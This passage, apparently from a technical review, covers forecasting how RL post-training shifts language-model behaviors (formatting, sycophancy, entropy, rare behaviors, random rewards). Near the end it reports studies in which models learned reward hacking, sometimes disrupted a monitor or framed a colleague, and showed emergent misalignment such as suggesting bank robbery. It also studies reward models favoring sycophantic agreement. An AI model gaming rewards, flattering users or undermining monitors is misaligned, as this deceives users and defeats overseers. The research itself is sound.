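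The researchers measured the covariance again on the policies at step 400, at two values of β. At β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting after the cut had grown to 2.08 times its starting value, which fits the overshoot. At β = 0.005, it had changed sign for all three starting policies, so a reward model built to make formatting less valuable now favored formatting, relative to the placebo, on the answers the policy had learned to write. Those answers were 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo's, but the researchers don't know why the sign changed.

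After the price rise, the covariance fell to about two thirds of its starting value at both settings. At β = 0.02, it fell by the same amount on the placebo policy, so general drift during training can explain the decline.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point mathematically. A reward model's measured reliance on a feature depends on the responses used to measure it, so an edit that removes the reliance on a fixed set of test responses can leave it in place on the trained policy's responses. The paper proves that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish an edit that works from one that shifts the pressure to another feature or reduces true quality. Forecasting from the current policy's samples avoids this mismatch at the start of training, but the mismatch returns as the policy moves away from those samples.

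### How much one testbed can show

In the follow-up experiments, the researchers wrote down 19 hypotheses with numerical criteria before the runs.

| Experiment | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward spreads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Real replacements | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal rises and cuts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The hypotheses about the direction of feature changes and the frozen κ for real replacements did well throughout. Most failures concern length drift late in training or the explanation of what happens after price cuts. The link between KL and the late gap, the original estimate of β₀ and the changing covariance at step 400 all come from exploratory analyses. These findings are good reasons to monitor a run, but they only weakly support predictions about it.

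The statistical intervals understate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the covariance's 82% runs from 80% to 88%, but it reflects variation among six starting policies that share a base model, training data and a proxy. The measured change in the reward for a header differed by at most 0.04 among them. The experiment has roughly six observations, plus the three real replacements, to support claims about new edits, and one observation to support claims about new language models.

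The choice of features also suits this proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues found that formatting accounted for 35% of the excess gap when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy, but at most 4% under a Llama proxy. Policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid answering. Those that started from Qwen left 67% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% before training. A forecast limited to headers, lists, summaries, resource lists and length would have missed that change. The covariance method could include non-answers as a feature, but this experiment didn't test the method on any behavior that requires a judgment about meaning to detect.

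Some evidence suggests that formatting behaves similarly in larger models. The earlier study examined three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and formatting became more common in all three during preference training. Nobody computed a covariance forecast for those models beforehand, so the finding supports using formatting as a test case but doesn't show that the method is accurate at that scale.

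## Tests on sycophancy, large training runs and combined policies

The experiment with edited reward models covered features that simple rules can count, in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Other researchers have tested related forecasts on flattery, which can only be detected by judging what the text means, and on a model about 300 times as large.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor a response that agrees with a mistaken user. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a published test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others they challenge the model's previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three reward models with 0.4 to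 7 billion parameters then scored the responses.

On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rates were similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one didn't lower the rate.

To test the forecast, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. As n grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

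The same reward model measured the gaps and selected the responses, so this is an easier test than a training run would be. It could still have failed, because best-of-n ranks responses that a model gives on its own, while the gap compares average rewards for responses that another model wrote on instruction. The result concerns only the direction of the change, but it suggests that a reward model's tendency to favor agreement carries over from one source of text to another.

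Forecasting the size of the shift would also require measuring how often the base policy agrees without being told to. Half the responses in the balanced pool agree by design, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the base policy agrees 5% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for that policy, and a covariance computed from the balanced pool would overstate the shift about fivefold.

The evidence from reinforcement learning comes from a single checkpoint, trained with PPO from the same starting model. Across all prompts combined, it agreed with users more often than the starting model did. This is compatible with the forecast even though correcting the user earned a higher reward on most prompts, because the average covariance depends on the size of each reward gap and how often the base policy agrees on that prompt. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of +1 (favoring agreement) and an agreement rate of 50%, while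 the other 65% have a gap of −1 and a rate of 5%. The average covariance is then 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.65 × 0.0475 = +0.057, so agreement should rise.

Without those figures for the real prompts, the checkpoint neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast. A better test would check whether PPO raised agreement on the prompts with positive gaps and lowered it on the rest. The paper's appendix describes this comparison, but the published results give only the overall rate.

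### Reward gains across 318 training runs

Reflection tried this kind of forecast while developing Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active per token. The company trained two models separately and then merged them. The forecasts come from its work on the "alignment teacher", the model it trained for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness.

The starting point is the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team scores a few dozen groups of responses from this checkpoint and records two numbers for each behavior. One is p, the share of responses that show it. The other is g, the gap in average reward between responses with and without the behavior, measured in within-group standard deviations. The forecast is

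rate of change of log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p),

where c is a learning constant for the whole training recipe.

The formula follows from GRPO's normalized advantages, which average to zero within a group. Responses with the behavior have an average advantage of (1 − p)g and make up a share p of the group, so they raise the behavior's log weight by c × p(1 − p)g. The other responses lower the log weight of the behavior's absence by the same amount, which is why the formula has a factor of 2.

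Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but under the exact replicator equation the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to g alone. The extra factor p(1 − p) resembles the "warped" rule for plain gradient ascent, where common responses move faster than rare ones. The two equations predict the same direction of change but different speeds for rare behaviors. If g is constant, a rise from 1% to 50% takes 3.3 times as long as a rise from 20% to 50% under the exact equation, and about 17 times as long under Reflection's. A team that uses the wrong equation could badly misjudge when a rare behavior will become common.

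The forecast rate for the reward itself is c times its within-group standard deviation, as in the earlier calculation for GRPO. As that standard deviation shrinks, the reward levels off at about pass@k, the share of prompts that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Reflection fitted c on one completed run, then compared forecast and realized gains for each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79 (62% of the variance), compared with 0.46 (21%) for a forecast from the pass@k ceiling alone.

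This is by far the broadest test of the approach, and it shows that one constant can serve many runs of the same recipe. But the correlation would be the same if all the forecasts were too high or too low by a common factor. The runs also come from one laboratory and probably share many prompts and starting checkpoints, so they amount to far fewer than 318 independent tests. Part of the advantage over pass@k may come from the length of each run, which affects the gain but not the ceiling. The most important limitation for forecasting side effects is that the result concerns only the reward that the training was meant to raise.

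There is less evidence on side effects. With the same constant and measurements from before training, the equation predicted whether misbehaviors that graders could detect would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection plots some of these forecasts against the observed rates but gives no overall error. It did rely on the forecasts for its measures against heavy formatting.

In this equation, a behavior with p near zero barely becomes more common, however well it scores. Reflection ran into the same problem when it wanted the model to admit ignorance, because the starting policy rarely declined to answer factual questions. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples, about two thirds of which were abstentions. It then rewarded a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0.5 and a wrong answer with 0. The team sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and dropped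 questions whose responses all earned the same reward. Among the hardest questions, it kept only those with at least one abstention. These steps in effect created the within-prompt covariance that training needs.

Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

Measurements from the start of a run did not always predict its outcome. When the team rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be more concise, the model's initial conversation score stayed the same but rose much faster under the same training recipe. The reward equation can explain this only if the new checkpoint's rewards were more widely spread, or if c changed. In an early version of the recipe, the conversation score on held-out prompts peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward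 model. An equation for the optimized reward cannot predict this collapse, because a standard deviation is never negative and so the forecast reward can only rise.

### Entropy as the feature

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is the average of −log π(y), so it can take the place of a feature, with the complication that the feature itself changes whenever the policy does. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) includes a short derivation of the effect. Differentiating the entropy gives two terms, and the one from the changing feature is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. What remains is

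rate of change of entropy = −Cov(log π, rate of change of log π).

Under the idealized training step, log π changes in proportion to the advantage, so the expression becomes −η × Cov(log π, A). Entropy falls when the outputs the model already favors also score best.

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and a different one 20% of the time, and the common answer earns 1 point more. The covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.16 × log 4 = 0.22, so a step with η = 0.1 should lower the entropy by 0.022 nats. The exact fall is also 0.022, from 0.500 to 0.478. If the rare answer earned the extra point, the entropy would rise by about as much.

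*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to each token. The researchers tracked the covariance during training and found that it matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive, which explains why entropy kept falling. As with the Price equation, the algebra implies a close match. They recomputed the covariance as the policy changed, so this is good evidence for the mechanism but not for a long-range forecast from the base model.

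Cui and colleagues trained eleven public checkpoints from four model families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gains. A covariance with log π measured on the base model would therefore be out of date very early in such a run.

The researchers also fitted performance R as a function of entropy H, using the curve R = b − a exp(H). At zero entropy, R equals b − a, so a team that has fitted a and b can calculate a performance ceiling for a run that does nothing to preserve entropy.

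They then limited updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which kept entropy from collapsing. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for the method in an open-source training library, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0% on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These gains are better evidence that the covariance matters than the match with measured entropy, because the researchers intervened and observed the effect.

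Details of the training algorithm can overturn the forecast. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO under several clipping limits. Entropy collapsed with the usual upper and lower limits of 0.2, but rose when they raised only the upper limit to 0.28. The higher limit lets rare tokens with positive advantages gain more probability before clipping stops them. Entropy also fell without clipping, as a positive covariance implies.

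All these runs started from the same model and used the same kind of reward, so samples from the base model don't show how the runs will differ. If the clipping limit reverses the sign of a forecast, a fitted κ can correct it only if the team fits κ on runs with the same limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that the observed entropy depended on clipping and contradicted a simple argument from the correlation between reward and probability.

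Jin and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. They also found that making more updates on each batch of responses amplified the change in entropy, whether a fall or a rise. Their results also weaken the case for a ceiling. When they used a bonus to hold entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a loss of entropy.

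### Combining policies from earlier runs

A team that has already trained policies on several rewards can use them to preview the effect of a new one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from the tilted policy. If an earlier run reached the optimum for reward r_k, its log-ratio

φ_k(y) = log[π_k(y)/π₀(y)]

equals r_k(y)/β minus a constant for the prompt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α_k and the same β, the new optimum is

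π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(Σ α_k φ_k(y)).

The reward in the Great Wall example is 0.02 points per word, plus 3 for flattery, minus 5. Suppose one earlier run rewarded length at 0.01 points per word and another rewarded flattery at 1 point, both at θ = 0.1. The length run then gets a weight of 2 and the flattery run a weight of 3. Response D is 300 words longer than A, and A flatters while D doesn't, so D's log probability relative to A's rises by 0.3 in the length run and falls by 0.1 in the flattery run. The combination gives 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is θ times the 3-point difference in reward.

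When a new reward's weights are unknown, the researchers score a small sample of responses, center the scores and the log-ratios within each prompt, and fit the weights by regression. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full sample. Centering matters for the same reason as in the covariance forecast.

The share of the score's variance that the regression explains on held-out prompts is the coverage score:

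coverage = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared centered scores).

The combined policy then writes its responses token by token, with all the earlier policies running at once.

Most of the tests used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. For every new reward, the researchers also trained a policy directly and compared it with the prediction. On math problems, they made the prediction by combining a policy trained for correctness with one trained for response length. The prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The better of the two earlier policies was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

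On other combined rewards, the predicted policies usually recovered most of the trained policy's gain. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated training with a new seed on nine of these rewards. The prediction had the same median error as the second run, but the second run was closer on six of the nine. With GRPO, for all 32 combined rewards, the predicted policy was closer to the trained policy in KL divergence than the base policy was. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of responses, this held for only 13 of the 32, although the method often still predicted the score.

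The predicted size needed a correction, as in the covariance forecast. GRPO divides out the spread of the rewards, and DPO keeps only which response in a pair is better, so training on a combined reward moves a policy about as far as training on a single one. But log-ratios from unrelated runs partly cancel when averaged. If two unrelated runs have log-ratios of equal size and each gets a weight of one half, the average is only 0.71 times as large as either, so the researchers multiply it by 1.41. Without this correction, the method underestimated the strength of training.

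Policies are harder to predict when their rewards aren't combinations of the old ones. The researchers held out each earlier policy in turn and predicted it from the rest. For the GRPO and DPO policies, they counted coverage as high when the score was above 0.3. All the PPO policies scored below that, so the researchers split those policies at the median of a modified score.

| Training method | Gain recovered, high coverage | Gain recovered, low coverage | Closer to the trained policy than the base is, high coverage | Closer, low coverage |
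|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55% | 22% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO | 69% | 29% | 3 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO | 60% | 43% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Coverage is thus a useful filter within a set of policies, but no single threshold works for every set. In another group of four reward models, the method recovered 56% to 83% of the gain even though coverage was below 0.12, because the reward models largely agreed.

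The most practical test was to predict the policy that training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model would produce, using policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The prediction matched the full gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. A prediction from nine policies trained on other developers' reward models recovered 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from best-of-16. The smaller models in the family had learned from the same preference data as the large one, which made the task much easier, and the test covered only one target reward model.

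These experiments support exponential tilting's prediction that log-ratios add up when rewards do, but they also give evidence against an exact tilt. If every run had reached its optimum, each log-ratio would be its reward divided by β, apart from a constant, and the other policies' log-ratios would explain a held-out log-ratio exactly as well as their rewards explain the held-out reward. For ten policies trained on different reward models, the log-ratios explained a median of 88% and the rewards a median of 50%. Training seems to move the model in fewer directions than an exact tilt would, perhaps because some changes are much easier to make from the base model than others. That would fit the analysis in *Steepest Paths First*.

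The method needs earlier training runs because their log-ratios contain information about which changes the model learns easily, and samples from the base policy alone don't reveal this. It takes extra computation, but it produces a complete policy, so the team can read the responses and notice a habit that nobody had thought to measure.

Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the predicted policies show unintended effects, though finding such effects would be the main reason to preview a reward. They also warn about exploits that are absent from the scored sample. If δ is the part of the new reward that the earlier policies don't explain, then for small errors the KL divergence from the combined policy to the true optimum is about Var(δ)/(2β²), so high coverage implies a close match. But a rare response with a very large δ can make the true optimum completely different without lowering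 the measured coverage.

### Forecasts from fluctuations in the weights

The fluctuation-dissipation relation can also be applied to language models by letting the weights fluctuate instead of the responses. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the relation to study how parts of a model would respond to a change in the training data, such as a larger share of computer code.

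They start from a probability distribution over settings of the weights, w, in which settings that predict the training data well are more likely:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nθL(w)) × prior(w).

Here L is the average prediction loss, n is the amount of data and θ is an inverse temperature (the paper writes β). Replacing a small fraction h of the data with a new kind changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. This multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nθhΔL(w)), before rescaling. The result is an exponential tilt with −ΔL as the reward and nθh as its strength, so for any quantity φ that depends on the weights,

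shift in the mean of φ ≈ −nθh × Cov(φ, ΔL).

The susceptibility is this shift divided by nθh, or −Cov(φ, ΔL). The covariance is over settings of the weights, not over responses.

Baker and colleagues estimate it by starting from the trained weights and repeatedly taking small gradient steps with added random noise, while a pull toward the starting point keeps the weights nearby. They record φ and ΔL along the way. Their φ is the change in loss from varying only one attention head, a unit that carries information between positions in the text. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities separated the heads that help continue repeated sequences from those with other functions. But one common pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so any further distinctions depend on the small remainder.

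*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) breaks the susceptibility down by token, which shows the response when one token becomes slightly more common in the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes other work in which φ is the loss on one example and the change is in the importance of another, so the susceptibility estimates how much the second example influenced the first. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to find the change in data that should produce a desired change inside the model.

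These methods could help choose training data, but they can't replace the covariance with reward for the team with a new reward model, because they require access to the weights and many gradient computations, and they describe a change in the data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that a susceptibility describes an average over weights near the current ones, and a network may respond differently when training continues.

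## Changes that training makes outside the forecast

Even an exact tilt of the base policy, computed from unlimited samples, would miss some effects of real training. A training run has to find good responses in a limited number of tries, and it changes weights that all prompts share. A feature can therefore rise when its covariance with the reward is zero, or fall when the covariance is positive. These effects are separate from the errors described so far, which came from covariances that change or switch sign during a run and from rare high-reward responses that a small pool lacks.

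### How often a new behavior has to succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text games to find out when reinforcement learning picks up a behavior that the base model hardly ever shows. A familiar tool, such as a key, usually opens a chest, but in a few games the lock has changed and the player has to switch to another tool, such as a hammer. Every failure produces the same message, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If 5% of locks change, the chance that this one has changed is 57% after two failures. If the player has one move left at that point, using the hammer wins 57% of the time and using the key wins 34%.

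The researchers wrote all nine million games in the training data, so they could choose how often the base model saw a player switch at that point. When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

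A forecaster who knew the exact covariance at this decision would still have predicted the wrong direction. The covariance is positive because switching wins more often than trying the key again. But the covariance describes an average over all the batches that training might draw, and that average depends on the few batches that contain a successful switch, while a typical batch contains only successes with the key.

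Runs near this boundary usually learned everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups of attempts at one problem in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If q_i is the chance that a single attempt at problem i does this, N is the group size, and training presents each problem k times, the expected number is

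D = Σ k(1 − (1 − q_i)^N).

All of these quantities are available before training. In a curve fitted to 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch is about 10% at D = 10, 50% at D = 35 and 90% at D = 80.

Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, 5% of the problems require the switch, and one attempt in 100 at those problems switches and wins. The run should contain about 51 winning switches at any group size, but with large groups, several of them fall in the same group, where the extra ones add little.

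| Attempts per group | Groups on problems that require the switch | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 80 | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 18 | 23% |

The experiments showed the same pattern. Given the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the most common switch with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

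With four or eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, which no run had learned before. The curve gives 15.1, but it was fitted partly to these runs. Short trial runs are a poor substitute for a long one. When the researchers split one budget into eight restarts from the base model, only 3 of 10 seeds ever learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 without restarts.

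The threshold of 35 successful groups applies to one training recipe. Runs needed two to three times as many at lower learning rates, and about one and a half times as many with a strong KL penalty or with GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. A team would have to fit its own threshold on past runs, as it does for κ. The largest model tested had 85 million parameters, and the reward was pass/fail. With a reward model that gives graded scores, it isn't obvious what to count as a success.

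If the threshold carried over, a behavior that succeeds in one of every 3,000 responses would have about even odds of becoming common in a run of 102,400 responses. A pool of 3,200 responses would contain no example of it about a third of the time.

### Amplification or discovery

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k tries. Training raised pass@1, but once k reached the hundreds, the base model solved more problems than the trained one. On two mathematics benchmarks, at most 1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model, when both had up to 1,024 tries per problem.

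In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) extended the comparison to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with the reasoning model it started from. Yang divided every change in pass@1 into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is the effect of answering before the token limit, and reliability is the effect of being right more often among finished answers. Reach is the trained model's score on problems the base model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the base model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight.

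At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers accounted for 82% of the change. Reliability rose in all sixteen models whose starting points already finished at least 93% of their physics answers at the limit used in training. Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five of these successes held up.

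A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, so this test makes reach easy to find, which makes the low result more convincing. However, net reach subtracts losses from gains. A model that gained the ability to solve 5% of the problems and lost the ability to solve another 5% would score zero, though both changes matter for forecasting side effects. These runs also started from models already trained on stronger models' answers, which probably left less to discover.

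The main contrary evidence on language models comes from prolonged training. In the 2025 study ProRL, Liu and colleagues reported that long runs expand the set of problems a model can solve. A later version, ProRL v2, is among Yang's 20 models, and its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing its answers, though physics was a small part of its training data. The longer runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues are clearer evidence of discovery, because the researchers controlled how rare the behavior was at the start.

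The exact tilt is compatible with both views. Suppose a correct method appears in one response in 100,000 and scores 1 point more than every other response. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the method's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it should end up in 18% of responses. Some researchers would call that amplification, since the base model could already produce the method. In practice it's a new behavior, and a pool of a few thousand base-model responses would almost certainly not contain it.

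Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much training is done and how many tries the base model gets. Small gains in reach from fairly short runs on open models are weak evidence about the gains from much larger runs, such as Reflection's.

### When training loses useful responses

A behavior that is common in the base model can also become too rare during training to learn from. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no covariance between reward and features, even when all the responses are wrong.

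In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen3-8B to decide whether to join a conversation or stay silent. Decision quality stayed about the same, which they attribute to prompts on which all eight responses made the same wrong choice. Increasing the usable training signal by an estimated five to ten times didn't help. If a model makes the wrong choice 90% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 43% of groups. At 99%, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups, so the most confident mistakes are the hardest to correct.

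In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that good responses can become rare even while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse. They measure a policy's coverage by the expected number of draws needed to get a best response, averaged over prompts. In their construction, the base model needs at most six draws. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, this number first grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is how close to the maximum reward the run has to get. Training then stalls for a very long time because the best response is too rare to produce much of a gradient.

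The proof uses exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights cause the collapse. A small example shows how it can begin. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a 20% probability and a reward of 1, a common answer has a 60% probability and a reward of 0.9, and 200 bad answers share the remaining 20% and have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.74, and the best answer's covariance with the reward is +0.052, so the forecast is that it will become more common. But a plain gradient step makes it slightly rarer, even though the average reward rises. The step gives more weight to answers that are already common, and the 0.9 answer gains so much probability that the best one loses some.

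A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't reliably prevent this. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly maximal reward is also too weak to stop the early decline. Huang and colleagues show that it helps to reset the reference, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the base model. ProRL and the training of DeepSeek's models both used such resets.

If training reaches the optimum m times, with a reset after each, the tilts add up, so the response coefficient κ relative to the base policy is m/β instead of 1/β. A forecaster who knows β but not the number of resets could badly underestimate the shift.

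The theorem describes a constructed worst case with one prompt, and it isn't known how often coverage collapses in real language models. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it always samples from the base policy.

### Random rewards

If a coin flip decides each reward, the reward is independent of every feature. The covariance and all higher-order terms are then zero, and the exact tilt leaves the policy unchanged on average. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with GRPO in *Spurious Rewards*, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

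Training with random rewards also eventually raised the share of the model's answers that contained Python code from 65% to 95.6%. The model wrote this code as part of its reasoning but couldn't run it. Answers with code were right about 61% of the time, roughly twice as often as answers without it, so writing code more often improved the score even though the reward didn't favor it. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, which have different habits.

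Part of the gain may reflect a poor starting score. A companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved the same model's score by 19.4% without any training.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change in habits to clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, upward pushes on a token stop once it reaches 1.2 times its starting probability, which is 2.4% for a token that starts at 2%. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common habits gain. Shao and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper and as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

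*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this. In its runs with the same model and random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and by the paper's calculation, the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The ratio alone doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because the ordinary signal averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias can add up over hundreds of steps.

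The paper's explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are wrong. If n of G responses are correct, random rewards reduce the signal in favor of correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. This is the whole signal that correct rewards would provide, so the average signal left is zero. The argument could explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why random rewards improve them.

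Another possibility is that the models had already seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to training activating memorized answers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* found similar gains in a Llama model, but that model's base and teacher also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

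Chance can also change habits in a single run. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift. A trait that doesn't affect survival can still spread through a small population or disappear from it, because some individuals happen to have more offspring. The trait's average frequency over many populations stays the same. If a habit found in 65% of answers drifted without bias until it was universal or gone, it would become universal in 65% of runs. This fits Shao and colleagues' observation that results without clipping varied greatly between seeds.

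The cause of these gains is still unsettled, but a team can measure the effect in its own pipeline. A few control runs would show which features change even when rewards are random, and how much they vary. Wang and colleagues used a placebo reward model for a related purpose in the test of edited reward models.

### Effects on other prompts

A covariance measured on the training prompts doesn't directly forecast behavior on other prompts. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training can strengthen a general habit that then appears on prompts where no response earned a reward. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to switch after failures on the other obstacles.

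Transfer can also produce behavior that nobody wanted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ways to make money, and its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

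A pool of car-maintenance answers would contain no mention of bank robbery, so the covariance would be zero. The team would have to sample unrelated prompts to see the behavior, and even then the base model would almost never show it.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

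Results from training on programming tasks are less consistent. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Sid Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in settings where the models could cheat. The models consistently learned to exploit the reward. Some also behaved badly in tests unrelated to programming, for example by disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague, but not reliably across models or runs. A team that forecasts more cheating therefore can't tell from that alone whether broader misconduct will follow.

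Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer an explanation for broad transfer. A model can learn to give bad answers only in the narrow domain, but this required an added KL penalty. The general solution, giving bad answers across domains, fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. In other words, the kernel connecting bad answers in different domains is large.

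Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when such effects will occur. Covariance with the reward doesn't predict this, but a team can limit the damage by sampling responses to a fixed set of unrelated prompts at every checkpoint. A team with access to the weights could also take a small trial step on the training data and measure how the probabilities of a few bad answers to those prompts change. This would estimate the first-order transfer, but not the effects of a long run.

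### Differences between seeds

Two runs with the same model, data and reward can move a feature in opposite directions. Mendi and Bent measured decision quality and also how much their model's decisions depended on its written reasoning. They either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with filler text of the same length. In the base model, cutting the reasoning changed the decision 27.7% of the time, and filler changed it 40.3% of the time. The 12.6-point gap suggests that the content of the reasoning had some influence on the decision.

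They then trained the model three times with the same accuracy reward, changing only the seed. The gap was positive in some runs and −7.0 points in another. Each run's result was statistically significant when tested across questions, with a p-value of 0.0015 for the negative one. But this test treats the trained model as fixed, so it can't show whether another seed would give the same result. The team has to repeat the training to find that out, since adding test questions wouldn't help.

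A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a forecast was good. Suppose the true average effect of a new reward model equals the standard deviation between seeds. If results vary independently and normally across seeds, one run with the new model and one control run will differ in the wrong direction 24% of the time. With three pairs of runs, the average difference will have the wrong sign 11% of the time. For smaller effects, three pairs aren't enough to judge a forecast.

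When a behavior either takes off in a run or doesn't, the average shift describes almost none of the runs. If half of the runs raise a behavior from near zero to 80% and the other half leave it near zero, the mean is about 40%, which no run reaches. The forecast should instead give the probability that the behavior takes off. The team can't check a forecast of 50% against a single run, so it has to compare many such forecasts with their outcomes, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did with ten runs per setting.
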